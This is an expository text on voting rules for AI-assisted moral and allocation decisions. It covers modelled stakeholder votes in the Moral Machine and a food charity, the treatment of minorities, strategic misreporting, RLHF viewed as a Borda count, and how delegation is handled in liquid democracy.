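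The theorem is correct, but averaging has already removed the disagreement that made the choice of rule important. Among the nine voters, "likeliest survivor" had both the most first places and the most last places. No single Thurstone–Mosteller model can produce that pattern, because in such a model the alternative that most often comes first also least often comes last. Instead of choosing between rules, the designer has chosen to average. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might describe the voters more accurately. It could represent opposing camps, but the theorem would no longer apply, and someone would again have to pick a rule.

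### What the accuracy figures measure

The Moral Machine website showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session, in each of which a car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. The data contain 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. The system describes each alternative with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many belong to each of 20 character types, from pregnant women to dogs, and how many there are in total.

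Fourteen answers are too few to determine 23 weights. To see how many would be enough, Noothigattu and colleagues created 20 artificial voters with known weights on ten features and used software to learn the weights from the voters' comparisons. They checked how often the learned models produced the same winner as the true weights in contests among five alternatives. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. When they doubled the number of features to 20, the match rate at 30 comparisons fell to 74.6%. The artificial voters' choices fit the model's assumptions exactly, so real voters would probably be harder to predict.

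Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few, and point to later work by Kim and colleagues that assumes all voters' weights come from a common distribution. Each person's model can then be fitted partly to everyone else's answers, which makes it better at predicting comparisons. But a ballot cast in one person's name then partly reflects what other people think.

On the Moral Machine data, Noothigattu and colleagues used 3,000 test dilemmas to compare the averaged model's choice with a Borda count of ballots drawn from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two alternatives and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the models therefore gave nearly the same results as counting their votes. The 1.3 million visitors were not asked about the test dilemmas, so the system's choices could not be compared with real votes. The test also did not compare the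 choices with any standard of right and wrong. If every individual model had overrated the lives of athletes, the agreement could have been just as high.

The choice of features also limits the models. Noothigattu and colleagues question whether gender and profession should count at all, and note that the data do not include probabilities or degrees of harm. A model therefore cannot learn that a voter cares mostly about whether a pedestrian would be killed or merely bruised.

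### Twenty-three voters at a food charity

A smaller project tested the approach with people who knew the problem. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff must choose a recipient for each donation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity's stakeholders on an algorithm to recommend one. Twenty-three people supplied models. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) lists them as three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers. The people who eat the food took no part; recipient organisations often had no reliable way of contacting them.

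Participants first made 40 to 50 comparisons between imaginary recipients. The features included travel time, the number of people served, local poverty and income, and how recently the organisation had received a donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have triggered prejudice. The software then fitted the same kind of model as for the Moral Machine. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, which assigned points for features such as a poor neighbourhood or a short drive. Those who continued later saw both models as unlabelled graphs, together with the cases where the two gave different results, and chose one to vote for them. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no such control over their modelled votes. Of the 15 participants who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

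Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons from each of 14 participants. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Accuracy ranged from 94% for one representative of a recipient organisation to 56% for one volunteer, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Noothigattu and colleagues give a figure of roughly 90% for this project, which fits the participants whose answers were predicted best.

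A model can predict a person's choices very well and still represent views that the person would disown. One representative rejected a learned model that predicted 90% of his answers and chose his own rule, which predicted 76%, because he thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. An employee found that comparing cases made her think about driving times, whereas writing rules made her think about poverty and income. She kept the learned model because it was closer to what the job allowed. As with the environmentalist who drives fast, the method of asking determined which views the software learned.

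For each donation, the 23 models rank the available organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. The software shows the twelve highest-ranked organisations to a human dispatcher, who makes the decision. All but one of the participants wanted influence to depend on role. The average of their proposals gave employees 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even donors put themselves at or near the bottom, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Only three employees took part, so each had about 15% of the vote, five times the share of each recipient representative.

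Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = all organisations get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
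| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly without lengthening the drives, which the charity had worried about. Previously, 20% of organisations got 70% of the donations, not because of a policy but because dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had served recently. Picking recipients at random brought the Gini index down to 32, lower than the algorithm did. The study compared the algorithm only with random choice and the dispatchers, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the vote and how much from using software that doesn't overlook organisations. One employee's model might have done nearly as well. Because this was a simulation, the study also didn't test whether the recipients would have accepted the food.

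The participants mostly liked the result. One volunteer called it "more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone, and several people said the exercise had made them more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. The staff learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than expected. Another volunteer found that employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the charity less than before, and she doubted that everyone else had put as much effort into their models as she had.

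### Which rules survive bad predictions

If models get one comparison in six wrong, their vote may differ from the one the stakeholders would have cast. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules tolerate such errors. They assumed that each voter has a true ranking of the alternatives and that the predicted rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking shrinks by a constant factor for every pair of alternatives it puts in the wrong order.

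They proved that Borda is robust to errors of this kind. If one alternative's true Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The theorem doesn't specify how large a gap a real vote would need, so they also simulated votes with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. The Borda rankings had no errors when there was little noise. With more noise, the errors were mainly swaps between alternatives whose scores were nearly equal.

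Rules based on pairwise majorities have no such protection. Suppose that 55% of a large electorate rank X first and Y second among many alternatives, while the other 45% rank Y first and X last. A majority therefore prefers X to Y. If the models reverse neighbouring alternatives one time in ten, they will wrongly predict that a tenth of the first group, or 5.5% of all voters, prefer Y. They will almost never make the opposite mistake about the second group, because those voters rank X and Y so far apart. The predicted vote is then 50.5% to 49.5% for Y, and adding voters makes this wrong result more certain. Kahng and colleagues proved that every rule, including Copeland's method, that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order can fail in this way.

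Borda was chosen for the food charity partly because of this result and partly because it is easy to explain. A rule is robust in this sense if it produces the same outcome from predicted ballots as from true ones, whether or not that outcome is a good one. In the example with the 55%, Borda would have chosen Y even with perfect predictions, since Y is first or second on every ballot. Anyone who thinks the majority's favourite should win has little reason to value Borda's robustness in such a case. Kahng and colleagues also warn that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because Borda and the pairwise rules measure margins differently.

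A pairwise rule such as Copeland can do well if the aim is to avoid badly inferior outcomes and the errors come from the voters. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) examines how far the winner's total benefit to the voters can fall short of the best available when voters make random errors in ranking. For both Borda and Copeland, the bound on this loss does not grow with the number of candidates. This may not hold for errors made by learned models.

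Kahng and colleagues also assume that the models err independently. If the models shared errors, perhaps because they all lack the same feature, those errors would not cancel out, just as shared errors among human voters do not.

### Whether the models are faithful

The first attempts to include stakeholders' moral views in allocating organs used a simpler method than voting. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Several sets of swaps may save the same number of patients, and the algorithm has to choose one. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which Freedman and colleagues asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. They combined everyone's answers into one weight for each type. The algorithm uses the weights only to break ties, so popular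 prejudice can never reduce the number of transplants.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to how the algorithm uses the weights. If nine people in ten would favour a young patient over an old one, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but nobody said that the young patient's transplant does nine times as much good. This matters because the algorithm adds up the weights of everyone a plan would match. A plan for one young patient (weight 9) and one old patient (weight 1) would beat a plan for two patients with a weight of 4 each, although the workers compared only single patients, not plans.

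Both methods assume that a person's answers today predict what the person would say next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by asking online participants to choose between two kidney patients in 60 cases per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases recurred, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours of work after the transplant, and weight.

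On the three easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, people repeated their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial cases they did so 86% to 88% of the time, where guessing would give a little over 50%. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six cases. Consistency could be lower in the general population, because the analysis left out people who failed attention checks or dropped out early. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of trolley problems by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

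Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of this instability. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 11 to 14 seconds rather than 9 or 10. People were least consistent when their estimated weights rated the two patients almost equally, as the Thurstone–Mosteller model predicts. Under this model, the second voter in the table above would choose Y over X about one time in six without any change of values. Modelled voting can therefore tolerate some instability, provided that the software collects enough answers to average it out.

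A change in the way someone decides would be more damaging, and Boerstler and colleagues found signs of it. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two linear models of the same person, trained on different days, agreed on 83% of the pairs on average. Models of an artificial participant who always followed strict priorities agreed on 89%. Well over half of the disagreement would therefore arise even with a perfectly steady voter, because 60 answers are few and a weighted sum may fit a strict order of priorities badly. The remaining six or seven points probably come from people themselves. Models of two different people agreed on 78% of the pairs, only somewhat less than models of the same person on different days, though the comparison is inexact because the models of different people were trained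 on all the sessions.

Unstable preferences limit what a modelled vote can achieve. A hospital could train its models on answers from a single evening, and they could accurately predict further answers from that evening while learning views that some voters would no longer hold a week later. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the models are more likely to capture settled views than passing ones. Repeated sampling takes effort, though. Only 35% of the people recruited for Boerstler and colleagues' larger study answered all 600 questions, and they were paid volunteers who didn't have to fit the questions around hospital shifts.

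More answers will not help if the model cannot express a person's preferences. Several participants in the food project favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, but a linear score can only rise or fall with size. Lee and colleagues tried adding squared terms, which captured such preferences better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, because the software had to estimate more weights from the same few answers. Some participants also judged common donations such as bread by different standards from rarer ones such as meat, so each of them needed two models, with about half the data for each. Language models that represent a person might get round this shortage of data, since they can use what people write as well as their choices. Procaccia's lecture describes one that uses someone's survey answers to estimate how satisfied they would be with a statement they have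 never seen.

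## How the counting rule treats minorities and dishonest ballots

Even if the software has learned every stakeholder's views perfectly, it still has to combine them into one decision. That step can leave a minority with far less influence than its size warrants, and it can give people a reason to misstate what they want. Noothigattu and colleagues merged their models by averaging the voters' weights, and critics have focused on that average.

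### Two groups and one average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, reduce the problem to two groups of voters, a majority and a minority that makes up a share *a* of the total. Everyone within a group has the same preferences. If patients have two features, each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with the weight on survival on the horizontal axis and the weight on life expectancy on the vertical axis. Only an arrow's direction affects which patient a group prefers, so Feffer and colleagues give both arrows a length of one. The angle between the arrows, φ, measures the groups' disagreement, from 0°, where they agree on every case, to 180°, where they agree on none.

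A comparison between two patients is another arrow, from the first patient's features to the second's. A group prefers the second patient if this arrow points less than 90° away from the group's own arrow. Feffer and colleagues assume that the arrows between patients point in all directions equally often. The groups then disagree about φ/180° of all pairs, which is half the pairs when φ is 90° and five-sixths when φ is 150°.

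The system decides by the weighted average, which is *a* times the minority's arrow plus 1 − *a* times the majority's. Lay the majority's arrow along the horizontal axis. The minority then contributes *a* cos φ across and *a* sin φ upwards, while the majority contributes 1 − *a* across. The average makes an angle θ with the majority's arrow, where

tan θ = *a* sin φ / ((1 − *a*) + *a* cos φ).

The average therefore departs from the majority's choice in θ/180° of all pairs. Because it lies between the two groups' arrows, the minority gets its way in each of those pairs. Dividing θ/180° by φ/180° gives the minority's share of the disputed cases, θ/φ. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

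| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

Under a proportional rule, every entry in the last column would be 30%. Averaging comes close to this when the groups nearly agree, but as they move apart, the two arrows increasingly cancel, and what remains points in the majority's direction.

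These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the arrows are equally long, but the model in the previous section gives longer arrows to steadier voters. If the minority's arrow were twice as long as the majority's, the minority would win 45% of the disputes at 90° instead of 26%. Real patients also don't differ in every direction equally often, since people with good chances of survival tend to have more years ahead of them. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would persist if opinions varied within each group, but their figures cover only the uniform case.

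Real answers to the Moral Machine support the same conclusion, though less directly. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained one model for each of 197 countries and a combined model on 100 answers from every country. They then posed 100 dilemmas with 100 alternatives each. In 84% of the dilemmas, the combined model chose the alternative that more countries ranked first than any other. Training on equal amounts of data from each country had not blended their views proportionally. But Chandak and colleagues had to select alternatives that divided the countries, because randomly chosen ones usually produced very similar preferences. On most dilemmas, then, a country with unusual views may lose little under the combined model.

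### What the majority gains by lying

So far both groups have been honest, but the majority could misreport its preferences. Suppose the majority cares only about survival and the 30% minority only about life expectancy, so that their arrows are at right angles. The majority could claim to prefer patients with fewer years left by reporting an arrow about 25° below the horizontal. The downward part of its contribution would exactly cancel the minority's upward pull, and the average would point along the majority's true arrow. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports, because its contribution is larger.

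They then look for a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite reports where neither group can gain by changing only its own report. The majority can always restore its preferred direction, so it wins every dispute in any equilibrium of this kind. In the right-angled example, the minority cannot do better than telling the truth, which gets it nothing.

An equilibrium exists only if φ is less than 180° − arcsin(*a*/(1 − *a*)), or about 155° for a minority of 30%. Beyond that angle, the majority's false report is so far from the minority's true arrow that the shorter path between them runs around the other side of the circle. The minority then does better by pulling in that direction, the majority has to shift its report back, and neither ever settles. For a minority of 45% the limit falls to 125°, so this cycle is most likely when the two groups are close in size and sharply opposed.

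The percentages in the table assume that patients vary evenly in all directions, but the majority can win every case without that assumption. Once the average matches the majority's arrow, the majority wins whatever the cases. This result does require people to know the size of each group and the direction of the average, and to report their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group need not conspire, since all of them gain from moving the average the same way. Still, one visitor among the Moral Machine's 1.3 million could hardly move the average, and would have had little reason to work out the best lie. A hospital committee of nine colleagues who know one another's opinions fits the theory better.

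The arrows' fixed length matters here too. If voters could lengthen their arrows, for instance by answering with unnatural consistency, either group could move the average to its own side by exaggerating enough, and no pair of reports would be stable.

### A decoy on the Borda ballot

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that replacing the average with a Borda count doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Among the nine ventilator voters, though, no group can gain by lying about the original three alternatives. Their ballots carry 27 points, so a winner needs at least nine, and neither the supporters of A (likeliest survivor) nor those of C (lottery) can get their favorite more than eight while the other groups are honest. If A's four supporters try to hurt B (youngest) by ranking it last, C wins, which is their own last choice.

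Adding a fourth alternative, D, which is to keep the ventilator in reserve, changes the points on each ballot to 3, 2, 1 and 0. All nine voters rank D last.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 17 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| A's four supporters submit A, D, B, C | 17 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| C's three supporters also submit C, D, B, A, and B's two submit B, C, D, A | 12 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

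A's supporters can make A win by moving D up to second place, which takes a point from B on each ballot. All four have to do this, because three dishonest ballots would only produce a tie, and they need a fair idea of how the other five will vote. If every group raises D above its rivals, as in the last row, D wins and the ventilator goes unused, which everyone considers the worst outcome.

Whoever chooses the options on the ballot can get the same result even if every voter is honest. If they replace D with a near-copy of A, such as "likeliest survivor, with ties broken by a coin toss", and everyone ranks the copy just behind A, then A gets 17 points, B 16, C 13 and the copy 8.

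### The same faults in AI training

Developers of language models run a count of this kind without calling it a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, software fits a scoring function to their choices, and training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would.

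A language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, and under this counting rule the number of paraphrases in the data can change the scores of unrelated answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

Training can also enlarge a majority. Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer one answer, 30% prefer another, and the untrained model gives the two equally often. The fitted scores then differ by the logarithm of 70/30. A setting, β, controls how strongly training favours the higher-scoring answer. The trained model gives the majority's answer 70% of the time if β is 1, 93% if it is 3, and 99% if it is 5. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if nothing restrains the training, the model always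 gives the majority's answer, however small the majority.

Some developers discard the minority even earlier, by keeping only the majority's label wherever labellers disagree. Even when they keep all the labels, asking each person for a single comparison can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is evenly and bitterly split, because both produce a 50–50 result. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the two apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

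A scoring function with limited flexibility can also misrank a pair of options on which every labeller agrees, because it has to fit all the comparisons at once and others may dominate the fit. A true Borda count cannot make this error. The proof shows that such cases exist but gives little indication of how often they occur in practice.

Labellers can also lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two answers. The first answer scores 0.5 on each of two features, and the second scores 0.75 on the first feature and 0 on the other. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second, so the first answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But if labeller 1 reports weights of 0.6 and −0.8, the two labellers' weights add up to 0.6 and 0.2, and the second answer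 wins by 0.45 to 0.4. As in the two-group model, the liar pretends to dislike what the other side wants. The paper also proves that for one recent training method, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

### Medians and random ballots

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean reduces the effect of exaggeration. The three voters in the previous section gave survival weights of 3, 2 and 1, and life expectancy weights of 1, 1 and 7. The medians are 2 and 1, so patient X gets the ventilator instead of Z, and would still get it if voter 3 raised her 7 to 70.

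When voters form two uniform groups, the median of each weight is the majority's weight, so the minority has no influence and the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that this might be considered worse than averaging. They add that no individual can gain by lying under this kind of median, but a group acting together sometimes can.

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on medians. It estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median for each feature and makes cautious assumptions where the data are thin. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The method assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which a hospital choosing among actual patients cannot do. Its guarantee of near-optimal results also requires the median to settle close to the mean as labellers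 are added, but in a population split 70 to 30 it would settle on the majority's view. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without special assumptions, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, deliver at most 1/*k* of the best achievable total benefit, where *k* is the number of labellers.

Drawing one ballot at random gives nobody a reason to lie. It also fixes the other fault of averaging, because over many draws a 30% minority wins 30% of the disputes. But the method is poor at choosing compromises. Among the nine ventilator voters, A would have a 44% chance of winning, C 33% and B 22%, although B is the only alternative that nobody ranks last. On average, between three and four of the nine would get their worst outcome. Feffer and colleagues also cite the objection that a "momentous" social decision should not rest on one person's preferences.

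A random ballot is also harder to use in AI training, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each alternative first. Suppose that half the labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pairwise contest is tied, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A random ballot would never pick B in the first population but would pick it half the time in the second, even though the comparison data are identical. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons and use them to set the probability of choosing each answer. Their method guarantees each group at least some fraction of its proportional share and limits how much a group can gain by lying. The guarantee covers only first choices, so it doesn't protect a widely liked second choice.

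### Sharing out many decisions

A system that makes many decisions can give each group its share without drawing lots. Chandak and colleagues study voting rules that do this, with voters marking the alternatives they approve of in each decision. Under one of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, the supporters of each chosen alternative split one point, which is added to their running totals. The rule picks the alternative that would leave its supporters with the lowest totals.

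Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. After the majority has won twice, each of its members owes 2/7. A third win would raise that to 3/7, while a first win for the minority would leave each of its members owing only 1/3, so the minority wins the third decision. After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three. The rule needs no knowledge of future cases. Proportional Approval Voting gives stronger guarantees but needs every ballot for every decision in advance, which a hospital cannot provide because it does not know who next month's patients will be.

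In the Moral Machine test, the proportional rules spread satisfaction among the countries more evenly than the combined model did, and left the less satisfied countries better off. Greater equality need not reduce average satisfaction much. When Chandak and colleagues applied the rules to ballots from American elections, Proportional Approval Voting produced almost the same average satisfaction as choosing the most popular option each time.

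These rules count decisions without weighing their importance. A minority could win three trivial disputes in ten and lose the seven that matter to it. The rules also give voters a new reason to vote dishonestly. Supporting a winning alternative uses up some of a voter's influence, so a voter who expects a popular alternative to win anyway can withhold approval and keep more influence for later decisions.

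A developer might keep several collective rankings instead of one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) examines how well a few rankings can represent a large population. One form of proportionality, which concerns pairs of alternatives, is not always achievable, but it is if the alternatives lie along a line and voters like them less the further they are from their favourite. Several rankings suit a chatbot that can offer several answers, but not a decision that allows only one outcome, such as which patient gets the only ventilator.

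### Rights that no vote may override

A minority can win its fair share of disputes and still lose the one that decides whether its members receive treatment. Fixed limits on the ballot, like those described earlier, can prevent this, because a right that no vote may override protects people however few they are. Such rights can also prevent some manipulation. If patients have a right to any available ventilator, alternative D cannot appear on the ballot, so A's supporters cannot use it as a decoy.

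Someone has to choose the rights, however, and that choice cannot be left to the votes they are meant to limit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* raises the same difficulty about written constitutions for AI systems, where someone must decide whose principles to include and what happens when they conflict. Adding more rights protects minorities on more issues but leaves less to vote on.

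### Fake voters

All these counts assume that each ballot comes from a different person. B won the original Borda count among three alternatives. Adding two fake ballots that rank A first, C second and B last would make A the winner, with 12 points to 11 for B and 10 for C. If the cheats instead copied the honest ballot of A's supporters, they would need four fakes for A to win.

The remedies for lying offer little protection against fake votes. Two fake votes for A raise its chance of winning under a random ballot from 44% to 55%. Voter 3's exaggeration had no effect on the median, but if she votes three times, her weights become the median and Z gets the ventilator. Proportional rules would give fake voters a proportional share too.

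In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) note that very few voting rules resist either lying or repeat voting when voters may submit any ranking. They hope that rules designed for learned preference models might do better, but leave the question open. For now, the practical defence is to check who is voting. That was easy for the food charity, which knew its 23 participants. An open website would have to ask for proof of identity, which could also drive away honest voters.

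## How delegated votes are passed on and counted

Once the hospital has checked who its voters are, it can let them hand their votes to one another. In a liquid democracy, the count then takes four steps:

1. Each voter either casts a ballot or names a proxy.
2. For every voter who named a proxy, software follows the delegation chain from one proxy to the next until it reaches someone who cast a ballot.
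3. It works out the voting weight of each of these people.
4. It counts each ballot as many times as its owner's voting weight and applies the voting rule.

Suppose the nine ventilator voters have only two alternatives left, A (likeliest survivor) and B (youngest). Voters 1 to 4 favour A and voters 5 to 9 favour B, so B wins a direct vote by five to four. If voters 5 and 6 make voter 7 their proxy, and 7 delegates to voter 1, then voter 1 casts four votes and A wins by seven to two, although nobody has changed their mind about the patients. Voters 5 and 6 chose a proxy who agreed with them, and they may not know that 7 has passed their votes to someone who favours A.

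If voters 8 and 9 also name each other as proxies, the chain from 8 leads to 9 and back to 8. Neither has cast a ballot, so neither vote is counted and A wins seven to nil.

### Cycles and absent proxies

Christoff and Grossi calculated the probability that delegation cycles leave no votes to count. They assumed that each of *n* voters picks at random among *n* + 1 options, which are the two alternatives and the *n* − 1 other voters. The probability that everybody delegates is then ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))ⁿ. That is 13.4% for nine voters, and it approaches 1/*e*², or 13.5%, as the electorate grows. They don't offer this as a realistic estimate. Under their assumption, only about two people on average would vote directly, even in an electorate of millions.

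The developers of LiquidFeedback, whom Christoff and Grossi quote, call cycles a "nonexistent problem". In their software, anyone who votes directly suspends their own delegation for that decision, which breaks the cycle. If voters 8 and 9 delegate to each other and 8 votes for B, both votes go to B. Grossi's later paper with one of the developers, *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, describes short cycles as a safeguard that people sometimes set up on purpose, since only one of two colleagues who delegate to each other has to remember to vote. But if neither votes, both votes are lost, along with those of everyone whose chain leads into the cycle. Votes are also lost when a chain ends at a proxy who neither votes nor delegates.

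Christoff and Grossi suggest treating delegation as repeated copying. In each round, every delegating voter adopts the current opinion of their proxy. Voters 8 and 9, who delegate to each other, both favour B, so copying changes nothing and their votes can count for B. If they disagreed, they would swap opinions in every round and never settle. The method only works if voters who delegate have an opinion to start with.

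In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) have each voter submit in advance a ranked list of proxies and, if they wish, a fallback ballot. The software tries the proxies in order and skips any who are absent. When it finds a cycle of delegations, it moves the lowest-numbered voter in the cycle to the next proxy on their list, or to their fallback ballot if the list has run out. It repeats this until no cycles remain. The process always ends because every move uses up an entry on somebody's list. In simulations where popular proxies failed, the method cut the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%.

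The choice of whom to move can affect who wins. If 8's fallback ballot were for B and 9's for A, both votes would go to B because 8 has the lower number. If the two swapped numbers, both would go to A. Li and Pournaras write that the choice does not affect correctness, and anyone who repeats the count will indeed get the same result.

A fallback ballot is also hard to fill in for people who delegate because they have no opinion. In *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) call it demanding to assume that voters can provide one, and they rely on ranked lists of proxies alone. These lists may be enough, since in many simulated networks, one or two backup proxies per voter gave almost everyone a chain of proxies ending with someone who voted (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2023, *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy*).

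### Choosing among several chains

With ranked lists, a vote can often reach several different people, so the hospital needs a delegation rule to choose among the possible chains. Suppose voter 4 is away, 1, 2 and 3 vote for A, and 8 and 9 vote for B. The other three delegate:

| Voter | First-choice proxy | Second-choice proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 (votes for A) |
| 6 | 7 | 8 (votes for B) |
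| 7 | 5 | 1 (votes for A) |

Depth-first delegation follows first choices until the next one would return the vote to someone already on the chain, and only then uses a second choice. Voter 5's vote travels through 6 and 7 to 1, voter 6's through 7 and 5 to 1, and voter 7's through 5 and 6 to 8. Breadth-first delegation takes the shortest chain, so each of the three votes goes directly to its voter's second choice. A wins by five to three under both rules.

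If voter 7 stays at home, the two rules give different winners. Depth-first delegation sends the votes of voters 5 and 6 to voter 8, so B wins by four to three. Breadth-first delegation sends voter 5's vote to voter 1 and voter 6's vote to voter 8, so A wins by four to three.

Under depth-first delegation, B wins if voter 7 does not take part. If 7 takes part, voter 8 receives 7's vote and casts it for B, but B loses because the votes of 5 and 6 move to 1. *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation* uses lists like these to show that receiving a vote can leave a proxy worse off. It proves that this cannot happen under breadth-first delegation, as long as the voting rule never penalises people for voting.

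Brill and colleagues compare six delegation rules, most of which evaluate a chain by its ranks. A chain that goes to a voter's first choice and then to that person's third choice has ranks 1 and 3.

| Delegation rule | How it chooses | Consistent chains | Proxies never lose by receiving a vote | Copy-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | Best rank at the first step where the chains differ | No | No | Yes |
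| Breadth-first | Shortest chain, then best ranks | Yes | Yes | No |
| MinSum | Lowest sum of ranks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diffusion | Works outwards from those who cast ballots, using the best-ranked links first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximax | Best worst rank, then best second-worst, and so on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda branching | Lowest total of the ranks that all delegating voters use | Yes | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking |

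Delegation chains are consistent, or confluent, if everyone passes on all the votes they hold to the same person. Depth-first delegation breaks this condition in the example, where voter 7 passes voter 5's vote directly to voter 1 but passes their own vote to voter 5. Voters would find it hard to hold voter 7 responsible for a choice that differs from vote to vote.

A delegation rule is copy-robust if two people's combined voting weight never changes when one of them pretends to vote independently by copying the other's ballot instead of delegating. Breadth-first delegation is not copy-robust. It gives 7's vote to 1, who votes for A. If 7 instead copies 1 and casts a ballot for A, 6's vote moves from 8 to 7, because 7 is 6's first choice and now has a ballot. A's lead then grows from 5–3 to 6–2.

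Brill and colleagues proved that no rule that compares chains only by their ranks can be both consistent and copy-robust. Borda branching avoids this problem by evaluating everyone's chains together, but it can produce ties. In the example, moving any one of the three voters to their second choice breaks the cycle with the lowest possible sum of ranks, which is four. If that voter is 5 or 7, all three votes go to voter 1 and A wins by six to two. If it is voter 6, all three go to voter 8 and B wins by five to three. Which patient gets the ventilator therefore depends on an order of priority among the voters, which is needed to break the tie.

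Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin showed that some such favouritism is unavoidable. No rule that sends each vote whole to one person can be consistent, copy-robust and anonymous (blind to who is who). Two voters who name each other first and different people second illustrate the difficulty. A consistent rule that treats them alike must send both votes to the second choices. If one of the two then casts a ballot, copying her second choice, the other's first choice has become available. A rule that follows this preference gives her an extra vote, so it isn't copy-robust. (The full proof also has to deal with rules that ignore the preference.)

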